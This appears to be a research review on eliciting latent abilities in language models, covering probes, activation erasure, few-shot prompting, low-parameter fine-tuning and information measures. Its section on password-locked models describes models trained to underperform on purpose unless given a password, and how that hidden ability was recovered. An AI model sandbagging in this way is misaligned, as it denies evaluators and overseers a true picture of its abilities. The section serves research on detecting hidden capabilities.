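| 4 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 36 (last) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Adding solved rounds did not help the probe read the map, and if anything it did slightly worse with them. Its score also stayed about the same from 0 to 32 rounds across the other layouts and the larger Qwen3 models. The model had therefore extracted this much of the layout from the walk without the help of demonstrations.

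The map's location in the activations did change. A probe trained on prompts without solved rounds read the map less well when the prompt had 16 solved rounds. The researchers also compared the planes found by separately trained probes, using a measure of overlap that is 1 if two planes coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In the last layer, the overlap between the planes for 0 and 16 rounds was 0.19. Between 16 and 32 rounds it was 0.88, so retraining the probe does not by itself produce a very different plane. The distances between the fruits changed little, so the map kept its shape while it moved.

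Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the new position makes the map easier for the rest of the model to use. This is plausible, but the measurements don't establish it, because any text placed before a question changes the activations. The map hardly moved between 16 and 32 rounds, even though the prompt roughly doubled in length, which is some evidence against a simple effect of length. A better control would be a prompt of the same length that doesn't improve the answers. If the map moved just as far with that prompt, the move would not explain the gain.

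The researchers also report that the average activation shifts almost at right angles to the map's plane. This is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

Two other changes fit better with the idea that the model starts to use its map. With more solved rounds, the activations of the fruits in the pairs matched the grid more closely. The earlier study had found the map to be faint in that part of the prompt. Just before answering, the model also directed relatively more of its attention to the walk and less to the pairs, mainly in the middle and later layers.

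### What the probe adds to the scores

Researchers could not rule out from the accuracy figures alone that solved rounds helped the model work out the layout. The probe makes that unlikely, because the layout was just as readable without the solved rounds. It shows that the model had at least part of the information it needed when it failed.

The probe does not show that the model already had a procedure for using the map. The solved rounds may have taught it to follow the same direction in the grid from a new starting point. In the coordinates test, some models applied the rule without solved rounds once the prompt gave them the layout, which suggests that they could already do this. But those were Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models, which Matsutani and colleagues did not test. Repeating the coordinates test on Qwen3 would show whether it had the map and the procedure but failed to combine them.

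The map was also far from perfect. With an AUROC of 0.78, the probe sometimes ranked distant fruits as closer than neighbours. The score also measures only how well the probe tells neighbours from other pairs, and the walk already shows which fruits are neighbours by putting them side by side. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that copying between adjacent words could also explain the mirrored layout. A probe that directly predicts the fruit two steps to the right would be a stricter test of what the model had worked out, because finding that fruit requires a consistent sense of direction.

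### Erasing the map

Information that a probe can read may still have no effect on the model's answers. To test whether the map had one, Matsutani and colleagues removed it from the activations and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. At every layer, they replaced the activation h of each fruit in the final walk with

h − Π(h − h̄)

where h̄ is the average over all the fruits and Π picks out the part of a vector that lies in the map's plane. After this change, the fruits all have the same position in that plane, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. Since other directions may hold copies of the map, the researchers then trained a new probe and erased what it found, repeating this 20 times.

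Changing a model's activations can harm its performance, whatever information they contain. As a comparison, the researchers therefore erased the same number of random directions at right angles to the map, changing the activations by the same amount. The table shows how much each kind of erasure lowered the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability, averaged over the five layouts. A drop of 0.10 means that the probability fell by about 10%.

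| Model | Map erased, no rounds | Random directions erased, no rounds | Map erased, 16 rounds | Random directions erased, 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Erasing the map did less damage than erasing random directions when there were no solved rounds, but slightly more when there were 16. The difference shifted in this direction for all 15 combinations of model and layout, and the shift was statistically significant in 12 after a correction for 15 comparisons. Llama, Gemma and Ministral models gave similar results on the square grid of 16 points.

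Matsutani and colleagues conclude that solved rounds make the model rely more on its map. Their figures support this only relative to the control, which erases random directions. Averaged over the three models, erasing the map did about the same damage with 16 solved rounds (0.083) as with none (0.085), while the damage from erasing random directions fell from 0.176 to 0.062. Erasing the map did clearly more damage with solved rounds only in the largest model.

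The researchers also measured the damage as a share of the right answer's original probability. By that measure, erasing the map did tend to do more harm with 16 rounds. But these ratios can become very large when the original probability is close to zero, so the logarithms are probably a better guide.

The damage in the control may have fallen because solved rounds give the model other ways to find the answer, so disturbing the walk matters less in general. The damage from erasing the map did not fall with it, which suggests that the map made up a larger share of what the model still took from the walk. This is evidence that the model used the map, but it is much weaker than a clear rise in the damage from erasing the map would have been.

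The erasure was also incomplete. In layer 20 of the 4B model, a newly trained probe still scored about 0.70 after the 20 repetitions, down from 0.78, so the true effect of the map could be larger than the effect in the table.

### Finding the answer by elimination

A model can improve at this task without using the walk. In the small grid above, the four pairs and the question mention nine of the twelve fruits. No fruit in this example occurs twice, so the answer must be banana, date or cherry. Guessing among these three will be right a third of the time, compared with a twelfth for guessing among all twelve.

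The same thing happens on the real square grid of 16 points, where six pairs and the question use 13 words and leave three. Solved rounds make the pattern easy to learn, because their answers are always words that do not appear in the pairs. The earlier study also gave its models six pairs on this grid for the two-step rule, so its best accuracy of about 40% was only slightly above what elimination would give.

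Matsutani and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the walk in the question, which destroys the information about who is next to whom. The three Qwen3 models still did nearly as well as they had with the original walk, so most of their improvement seems to come from elimination or some other method that doesn't need the layout. This makes the probe results harder to interpret, because the researchers studied the map most closely in these models.

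Accuracy also depended on what the solved rounds contained, not just on the extra text they added. It dropped substantially when the researchers removed the walks from the rounds, leaving only the pairs and answers. It dropped further when they kept the walks but replaced the right answers in the pairs with random fruits, and further still when they kept only the walks. The drop with random answers suggests that the models learned something about the rule from the rounds. In Min and colleagues' classification tasks, by contrast, random labels had barely mattered.

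The results were clearer for three closed models, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, which all did much better with an intact walk than with a shuffled one. GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 solved rounds, while guessing after elimination would score 33% on the 16-point square grid. These models must have used the order of the words in the walk, but they could have used it only to judge which fruits were close together, without having a complete map. The researchers could not probe these models, which show the best evidence of using the walk, because outsiders can't examine their activations.

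To separate the two parts of the improvement, the researchers also counted how often a model chose one of the three remaining fruits, and how often it was right when it did. Both figures rose with the number of solved rounds. On the second measure, where guessing gives 33%, Llama 3.2 3B improved modestly, while the larger models, especially the closed ones, improved much more. Matsutani and colleagues accept that elimination accounts for a large part of the gains and that using the map is one of several causes.

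The closed models had to answer with a single fruit and no explanation. GPT-6.1-Terra and Qwen3.7-Plus ran with reasoning switched off, and Gemini 3.8 Flash ran with little reasoning. An obvious alternative to solved rounds is to ask the model to write down the grid before it answers, and nobody has shown that this fails for these newer models. The strict claim requires failure under every reasonable prompt, so it remains unproven here even for the model that improved most.

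### Puzzles, websites and Othello

Matsutani and colleagues then tried solved rounds on four less artificial tests, and scores were higher on all four than without them. They plot these scores without listing them, but they state the scores that some trivial strategies would get.

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. The demonstrations were solved puzzles with different rules. The models tested rarely produced complete solutions, so the researchers counted the share of cells with the right colour, allowing two attempts. Copying the input unchanged gets 51.4% of the cells right on ARC-AGI-1 and 57.2% on ARC-AGI-2, and filling the grid with a single colour gets 37.4% and 16.5%. A model could therefore raise its score considerably by learning to return a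 grid of the right size that resembles the input, without finding the rule.

On Mind2Web, the model chooses the next action on a web page, such as clicking a button. The test had 177 tasks with 1,373 steps on websites that did not appear in the demonstrations. The solved examples show how to choose from a list of page elements and how to write the answer, so part of the gain could be format recovery.

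In the Othello test, the prompt lists 8 to 52 moves without mentioning Othello, and the model has to add a legal one. A randomly chosen square is a legal move 15.9% of the time, and a randomly chosen empty square 41.4%. If the demonstrations taught a model only that the answer is never a square already on the list, its score could rise from 16% to 41% without any knowledge of the board.

The results show that ordinary few-shot prompting works on several kinds of task when each example comes from a new puzzle, website or board, but they don't show why it works. The researchers did not use probes or erasure on these tests.

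The ARC-AGI result is relevant to demonstrations that follow a different rule. Such demonstrations lowered accuracy in Shabtay and colleagues' picture tests, but in those tests the model had no other evidence of the rule. Each ARC-AGI puzzle includes its own examples, so the model can see that the rule changes from one puzzle to the next.

### Image models controlled from inside

Another way to look for an unused ability is to change a model's activations directly and see whether it then succeeds at the task. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, did this with small image generators. They trained the models to draw large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training images. A model could succeed only if it had learned to vary size and colour separately.

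The researchers saved copies of each model during training and tried three ways of getting each copy to produce a small blue circle. First, they gave it the ordinary prompt, which for these models is a list of numbers for colour and size. Second, they added the component for "blue" to the model's activations. Third, they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for instance by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

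With the ordinary prompt, some of the five models drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never learned to. With either of the other methods, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps, but neither method worked before then. This shows that the intervention did not simply supply the missing ability. If adding "blue" were enough to make any model draw a small blue circle, it should have worked from the start.

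In a further test, the researchers used models that eventually learned to follow the ordinary prompt. They took the prompt-processing part of each model as it was at the end of training and put it into an earlier copy of the same model. The earlier copy could then draw the right image from an ordinary prompt, starting at about the point in training when the other two methods began to work. The model had apparently learned to draw the image before it learned to connect the prompt to that ability.

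Park and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of faces. Their model had not learned to produce images of women with hats from an ordinary prompt even after two million training steps, but changing its activations produced such images after about 500,000 steps.

This is better evidence of a hidden ability than the language experiments provide, because the same intervention failed on earlier copies and worked on later ones. But the images were mostly very simple, and the models were not language models. The exaggerated colour is also still a prompt, so the ability to produce small blue circles was hidden from the ordinary prompt but not from every prompt. Even this case therefore does not satisfy the strict claim.

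### Stored task vectors

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ELICIT*, tried to get the benefit of demonstrations in language models without putting any in the prompt. Yan and colleagues later used "domain-invariant neurons" to choose which text examples to show, but ELICIT inserts activations into the model directly. The researchers gave a model 16 solved examples of a task and recorded the activation θ at the end of the prompt, which they call a task vector. When the model later received a question without examples, they added the vector to its activation h at one layer:

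h̃ = h + 2θ

They stored ten such vectors for each of 20 tasks, along with the layer where each vector worked best. They used a separate classifier to compare each new question with the stored prompts, and inserted a vector only if the match was good enough. This raised Mistral 7B's average score from 28.2% to 43.7%. With 16 real examples of the task in the prompt, the model scored 53.0%.

The result closest to a cross-domain test came from a library with only mathematics vectors. It raised Mistral's mathematics score from 2.6% to 21.3% and left its scores in other subjects almost unchanged. Most of this gain probably came from giving answers in a usable format rather than from a hidden ability in mathematics. Both mathematics tests are multiple-choice, one mostly with five options and the other with ten, so guessing would earn about 15%. A score of 2.6% means that most answers were not usable.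 Fixing the format could therefore account for the rise to about 15%, which would leave about six points for improvement in mathematics itself.

The classifier almost never used mathematics vectors in other subjects, so the stable scores there don't show that the vectors were harmless. It selected an average of 9.8 vectors for each mathematics question, 0.1 for each reasoning question and none for questions about language, general knowledge or safety. One of the few exceptions was a chemistry question about balancing the equation for burning methane, which Mistral then answered correctly. When Wang and colleagues forced the model to use the best-matching mathematics vector for every question, performance in language understanding and general knowledge fell considerably. The experiment gave a negative result on whether help with mathematics brings out abilities in other subjects.

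The full library of stored vectors sometimes helped with tasks that were not in it. Llama 3 8B's score on school psychology questions rose from 54.2% to 70.0%, although none of the vectors came from psychology questions. On a test of whether sentences make sense, however, its score fell from 72.0% to 63.4%. The psychology gain also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers left out the instruction that introduced the questions, the model scored 62.7% without a vector and 66.0% with one. Much of the 15.8-point gain may therefore have come from undoing the harm the instruction had caused.

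## Fine-tuning tests of whether an ability was already there

Probes look for information in a model without changing the model. Researchers can also train the model a little on the task, which is called fine-tuning, and see how much training it needs to succeed. If a tiny amount turns failure into success, the model must already have had most of the ability, because so little training couldn't have taught it.

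The strength of this argument depends on how researchers measure the amount of training. The number of examples is a poor measure because one long worked solution can contain more information than a hundred one-word answers. Several recent studies count parameters or bits instead.

### How few parameters are enough?

Full fine-tuning can adjust all of a model's parameters, often billions of them. In the experiments for *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training could adjust only a few, chosen at random. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement this recovered:

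share recovered = (score after limited training − original score) / (score after full fine-tuning − original score)

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The results fit a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. The pattern held across subjects, task formats, model families and sizes.

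If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That is too little to hold a school subject, so the rest of the model must have contained most of the knowledge needed. But 50% is the best case, and the measure doesn't separate ability from format. Suppose a model scores 5% on questions with four options because most of its answers are unreadable, and 45% after full fine-tuning. If training a few parameters only gets it to answer with a letter, it will score 25% by guessing, which closes half of the gap between 5% and 45%.

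Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained as few as 13 parameters in a version of Qwen2.5 7B that could already follow instructions. Their method changes a weight matrix W, one of the large tables of parameters in the model, to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W and describe the directions in which W acts most strongly. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers can share. Thirteen of these numbers take up 26 bytes.

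On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the model scored 91% after reinforcement learning that trained 13 parameters and 95% when it trained 120. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce written solutions, brought it to only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters.

It is unclear how much of this was improvement. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but one of its tables gives 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one with 3 billion parameters. If the higher figure is right, reinforcement learning with 13 parameters added about three points, and supervised training made the model worse.

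The gains on harder mathematics tests are larger. The model trained on difficult problems this time, again with reinforcement learning.

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

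On average, training 13 parameters recovered about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 recovered 87%. The first and last rows come from another group's paper, so different test settings could account for part of the gain. Morris and colleagues also mention that the Qwen models' original training data may have included similar problems. Some of the ability might then be memory rather than reasoning, but the model would still have had it before anyone adjusted the 13 parameters.

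A model that learns from written solutions has to predict every word, including wording that has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. In reinforcement learning it gets only a score for each attempt, and Morris and colleagues suggest that this cleaner signal fits into fewer parameters. They estimate that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same result. So although success with a small update is evidence that the model already had the ability, needing a large one isn't evidence that the ability was missing.

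Small updates would also be weak evidence that the ability was already there if any network could learn the task with so few adjustable numbers. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) offers a rough comparison. A very small pretrained language model learned to tell positive from negative film reviews when training could vary only about 1,800 to 2,600 numbers, or 0.43% to 0.62% of the parameters under study. Two small networks trained from scratch needed 14% to 32%. However, the networks and tasks differed, and the paper warns against applying the result to large language models.

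### Counting bits

The number of trained parameters limits how much training can have added, but those parameters usually hold much less than they could. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure called excess description length (EDL), which estimates how much useful information the model took in.

The calculation starts from the model's loss on each training answer, which is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is 2 bits if p is 25%, 1 bit if p is 50%, and zero if the model was certain. It is also the number of bits you would need to send the answer to someone who has the question and an identical copy of the model. The definition is

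EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example before the model trains on it, ℓ₂ is the same for the second example, and so on. L is the average loss on new questions after training. The sum measures how much of the n answers the model couldn't predict before training on each one. Subtracting n × L removes the part that would still be unpredictable after training, such as arbitrary choices of wording.

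Suppose a model's losses on four examples are 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, and its final loss is 0.2. The losses sum to 3.0 bits, so the EDL is 3.0 − 4 × 0.2 = 2.2 bits. A second model also starts at 2.0 bits and ends at 0.2, but its loss falls evenly over 40 examples. Its average loss is 1.1 bits, so the sum is 44 and the EDL is 44 − 40 × 0.2 = 36 bits. Both models end up giving the correct answer a probability of about 87%, but the second took in about 16 times as much information to get there, so the first case looks like elicitation and the second like teaching.

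The two cases also differ in how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. If the first model trains on only one example, its loss on the next question is 0.5, so it has absorbed 1.5 bits. EDL per example falls to 0.95 bits after two examples and 0.55 after four, because the first example supplied most of the information and the others largely repeated it. For the second model, EDL per example rises from 0.05 bits after one example to 0.12 after four and 0.9 after forty. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall as a sign of elicitation and an initial rise as a sign of teaching.

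Neither total means much by itself, because EDL depends on the training method. If the first model had learned in such small steps that its loss took 40 examples to fall, its EDL would also have been 36 bits, even though its starting ability would be unchanged. A comparison is only fair if the training method stays the same. The theory also covers only supervised training so far, so it can't be applied directly to Morris and colleagues' best results, which came from reinforcement learning.

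### Why a few bits can be enough

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to explain these patterns. In one, called hypothesis collapse, a learner considers m possible rules equally likely, and a single example rules out all but one. This removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty, or 3 bits for eight rules. They add that an answer with k possible values contributes only log₂ k bits to EDL, so a yes-or-no answer could remove much more than one bit of uncertainty while adding only one bit to EDL.

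That last step is wrong unless there are as many possible answers as rules. If only one of the eight rules predicts "yes", the learner gives "yes" a probability of one eighth, so the answer takes 3 bits to encode, which equals the uncertainty it removes. If four rules predict "yes", the answer takes one bit to encode but leaves four rules possible. A surprising yes-or-no answer can remove more than one bit of uncertainty, but yes-or-no answers can't remove more than one bit on average.

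The main idea doesn't depend on this step. If a model already has eight skills that might apply, 3 bits are enough to pick one, however complicated the skills are, and the model then benefits on every later question. A model with none of these skills needs enough information to build one.

Learning an answer format also takes few bits, so it can look just like elicitation. For example, suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and writes long replies to questions with four options. Its losses on the first four examples are 6, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and its final loss is 2, so the EDL is 13 − 4 × 2 = 5 bits. The loss has dropped sharply with an EDL of only 5 bits, but 2 bits is also the loss from guessing at random among four letters, so the model has only learned to answer with a letter. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss only on the words that carry the answer, or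 teaching the format beforehand.

A model fine-tuned on random answers can memorize them, but this doesn't help it with new questions, so EDL should be close to zero. A low EDL is therefore a sign of elicitation only if the model also improved a lot.

Another toy model explains why EDL per example can rise during teaching. A task involves K separate concepts, and the language model has to see an example of each. Early on, most test questions involve concepts it hasn't seen, so it can use little of what it has learned. Each new example adds to what it can use. EDL per example peaks after about 1.8 × K examples, or about 36 for 20 concepts, then falls because new examples mostly repeat known concepts. A researcher whose smallest training set had 100 examples would see only the fall and might mistake teaching for elicitation.

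### Teaching a skill in advance

*Bits That Count* (2026) tests these ideas on real models, using tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example produced a large part of a model's best performance. Tasks classed as teaching needed orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level. Donoway and colleagues also report that shuffling the answers at random brought EDL close to zero, as the theory predicts.

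The classification is hard to check with ordinary tasks. If a model improves after 5 bits, researchers may conclude that it already had the ability, but they usually have no independent record of what it knew.

The strongest experiment avoids this problem by changing what the model knows. For a task that showed the teaching pattern, the researchers first taught the model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator. The task then showed the elicitation pattern, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good causal evidence that prior knowledge affects EDL. Some of the reduction could still come from practice with numbers or short answers, which the earlier training also provides. Teaching another model addition in the same notation instead would show how much.

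The researchers also found that elicitation and teaching differ in how much information the trained parameters can hold. When training can adjust only some parameters, the result falls behind full fine-tuning once EDL passes a certain number of bits per parameter. This limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching. At the elicitation limit, 100 parameters could hold 1 to 10 bits, which fits the finding that so few parameters can recover a large share of the gap. No theory yet explains why the limits have these values.

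### What carries over to prompts

A demonstration in a prompt doesn't change any parameters, so EDL doesn't apply to it directly. One could adapt the formula to demonstrations of the target task by measuring the loss on each answer as the prompt grows. The adapted formula still wouldn't suit a cross-domain demonstration, because it assumes that the test questions are of the same kind as the training questions. A model that can already do arithmetic would easily predict that the baker has 18 rolls left, so the loss would be close to zero. EDL would measure almost no information, even if the example completely changed how the model approached the problem about the runners. EDL also leaves out whatever the model learns from the question rather than the answer.

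Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use a measure that covers prompts as well as training. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task with the model's help:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given access to model θ

The program may put a prompt in front of each question, train the model on stored examples, or add stored parameter changes. The program's length includes any prompts, examples, or parameter changes it uses. The researchers compress the prompts and examples using the model itself, so text to which the model assigns high probability adds little to the length.

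With an empty prompt, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The shortest successful programs mostly used prompts, longer ones used training examples, and the longest used parameter changes. The smaller Olmo 3 7B reached at most 67.6% with any of these methods. The same network with random parameters never scored above 1.1%, so the ability came from the original training, not the programs.

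As in the other studies, some of the early gain probably comes from format recovery. The last few points could also require a long program. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, stopped improving on GSM8K only when the program was about 6.2 gigabytes long. Parameter changes take up much more space than the information they contain, so this doesn't prove that the model had to learn that much. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that all their lengths are upper limits, since someone may find a shorter program.

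Their prompts contained examples of the target task, but the same reasoning applies to examples from other tasks. The baker's problem and its solution come to about 110 characters, or less than 1,000 bits even without compression, and almost none of that is about runners. If this text gets a model to solve 45 of 50 ordering puzzles, nearly everything else needed to solve them must have come from the model. This is the best general argument for treating a gain from an unrelated example as elicitation.

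The number of bits doesn't show which part of the ability the model already had. A thousand bits are plenty to indicate that the text is a test, that the answer should be short, or that the solver should write down intermediate results. Ten bits are enough to pick one procedure out of 1,000. A short example can even convey a procedure that the model had never applied to such puzzles, if the model can carry out each step. The example reveals an ability if "ability" means carrying out the steps, but teaches one if it means combining them.

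### Two tokens instead of training

A model may need very little help to show an ability. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a model's reply and let it write the rest. Starting the reply with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay" raised the base model Olmo 3 7B's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75% without the fixed opening. Qwen3 14B rose from 72% to 87% when its replies began with "Alright" and a comma.

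The researchers collected the 20 openings that the model was most likely to produce on 30 practice problems. Without looking at the correct answers, they chose the opening after which the model's answers to the same problem agreed with each other most often. Choosing one of 20 openings takes about 4.3 bits of information.

Reinforcement learning had much the same effect, raising the probability of the "Okay" opening in Olmo from 14% to 65%. After the first two tokens, the trained and untrained models made similar predictions when given the same text. When the untrained model continued from an opening written by the trained one, it was about as accurate as the trained one. Although the training could have changed 7 billion parameters, it mostly changed how the model began its responses.

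The replies became longer, from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens on average, but length doesn't explain the gain, because some other openings led to replies twice as long as the "Okay" replies and scored lower than no fixed opening. Some of the gain may still come from format recovery.

Wang and colleagues also traced the effect to Olmo's training data. In one stage of the original training, 83% of the artificial reasoning texts began with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that stage's data and reran a shortened version of the training. When its replies had to begin with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500. A model trained on the original data scored 2.4% with the same opening, and on one problem it invented a puzzle about chicken nuggets. A similar edit made "Think duck duck goose" work as well as "Think step by step".

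A worked example from another subject could act in the same way. If the model copies the style of the baker's solution, its reply may begin as reasoning texts did in its training, and may then continue as they did. The subject of the example would then matter very little, which fits the finding that Gemma 3 27B made similar gains on ordering puzzles whether the examples were arithmetic, logic or everyday questions.

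These experiments also suggest that an instruction doesn't always have the same effect as an opening. In the models with shortened training, "Think step by step" scored 12% to 15%, while the best openings scored about 38%. The prompts and training data differed, so these scores aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a model may be able to reason even if it ignores a request to do so.

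### Models with a hidden ability built in

For most models, nobody knows for certain which abilities are hidden. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password showed what the model could do, so the researchers could measure how much of that ability other methods recovered. The design is still useful, although the models are now old.

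Solved examples in the prompt did not recover the locked model's ability. In mathematics, the model kept giving poor answers even with up to ten examples. Only prompts that contained something very close to the password helped. For the multiple-choice test, the researchers had trained the model to give poor answers even after a correct example, but they hadn't done this for mathematics.

Fine-tuning on the same kind of example worked much better. In tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training repeatedly on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because each short answer contains less information, which also makes the number of examples a poor measure of training.

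The good solutions mostly came from GPT-4, so they might have taught the model something new. The researchers therefore also used solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B, so they can't have copied the extra ability from its solutions. They often still scored well below what they scored with the password.

Some of the effect came from training of any kind. In two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's own poor answers raised the score slightly, but much less than fine-tuning on good solutions did.

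Reinforcement learning could also recover hidden abilities without any solutions to copy, but only if the locked model sometimes got an answer right, because training can't make successful attempts more likely if there are none. Reinforcement learning recovered less in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely found a good solution.

In the experiment closest to a cross-domain demonstration, the researchers password-locked a model in both programming and mathematics, then trained it on good solutions in only one of them. Performance recovered in the other as well. In the multiple-choice test, training on one group of subjects also improved performance on the others by varying amounts, even when each subject had its own password. Solved programming problems contain few answers to mathematics problems, so this is clear evidence that examples from one task can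 bring out a known ability in another, but the model had to be trained on those examples. The model had also learned to perform badly in both subjects during the same training, so undoing the habit in one could easily undo it in the other.

Abilities that researchers hide may be easier to recover by training than abilities a model naturally fails to show. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the task well with the password, which probably kept the good answers within easy reach. The password lock may also be a simple rule that a few examples can remove, while a natural failure can depend on the context in more complicated ways. In a small test with artificial functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover as models locked later.

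Prompting, by contrast, may work less well on the locked models than on ordinary ones. The locked models were trained to give poor answers whenever the password was missing, so they learned to ignore most of what a prompt contains. A model that fails at the runners puzzle has had no such training, so one example might help it even though ten did nothing for a locked model. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models a poor test of prompting methods.

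## How to test a single case

The baker's problem seemed to help a model put five runners in order, but one right answer is weak evidence. Suppose the tester writes 200 new puzzles about runners, each with four names as lettered options. The tester also adds four lettered options to the baker's problem and ends its solution with a line stating the final answer. The model gets 20 of the puzzles right without an example and 92 right when the baker's problem comes before each puzzle.

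A rise from 10% to 46% could come from a hidden ability, but it could also come from a faulty scorer, the extra text, the answer format or a method the model picked up from the example. The tester can check these explanations by changing one thing at a time. The table shows the results of this invented case, with a corrected scorer used in every row after the first.

| What comes before each puzzle | Right answers | Score |
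|---|---|---|
| Nothing, original scorer | 20 | 10% |
| Nothing | 54 | 27% |
| Meaningless text as long as the baker's problem | 54 | 27% |
| An example that shows only the answer format | 58 | 29% |
| The baker's problem | 92 | 46% |
| A solved puzzle about runners | 96 | 48% |

### Score the same replies again

Guessing would score 25%, so a score of 10% suggests that something is wrong with the scoring. The tester reads the replies and finds that the scorer accepts only those that begin with an option letter. Only 74 of the 200 replies do, and 20 of those are right. In the rest, the model wrote a runner's name or put the letter at the end. The tester writes a new scorer that looks for the requested final line and, if that line is missing, for a clearly stated option elsewhere in the reply. It marks 54 of the same stored replies as right.

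The model's answers are the same as before, so the whole 17-point rise comes from the change in scoring. That is almost half of the apparent 36-point gain. The new zero-shot score of 27% is about what guessing would score, so it is not yet evidence that the model can order runners.

Real scoring errors can be even larger. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight sets of cybersecurity questions. One model's replies scored 0.3% when they had to match the answer exactly and 80.0% when they only had to begin with it. Strong recent models lose points this way too. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest in linguistic reasoning, better reading of the answers raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

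The tester should count unreadable replies as wrong and report how many there were. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) calls the share of such replies the response error rate. Leaving them out can make the score badly misleading. In one test that Berriche and colleagues audited, Gemma 4 gave a readable answer to only 2 of 1,000 questions. Both were right, so a scorer that ignored the other 998 reported 100% accuracy. The tester also has to use the new scorer for every prompt, because correcting only the zero-shot score would bias the comparison.

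If a limit on reply length keeps the model from writing an answer, a better scorer can't recover it. The tester would have to raise the limit and run the model again. In the cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on one test because the service didn't accept a reply limit as low as five tokens. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

Forced choice removes the need to interpret written replies, but it stops the model from reasoning before it answers. On one set of questions in the audit, Gemma 4 scored 86.6% with forced choice and 45.7% with written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. Written answers with a careful scorer are probably better for puzzles that take several steps.

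### Add text without a solved problem

The baker's problem makes the prompt longer, and extra text can change a model's answers even if it is meaningless. *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows how misleading a comparison can be without a control for this. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on about eight labelled sentences to mark the names of people, places and organizations in news stories. They attached the same demonstrations to every sentence. The table shows the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many of the names it found with how many of its choices were right.

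| Text attached to each sentence | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.7 |
| Real demonstrations | 46.3 |
| Demonstrations with wrong labels | 46.2 |
| Random tokens | 41.3 |
| Random tokens drawn from the training sentences | 46.0 |

Random tokens produced 12.6 of the 17.5 points gained with real demonstrations. Anyone who compared only the first two rows would have concluded that the model learned from the content of the demonstrations.

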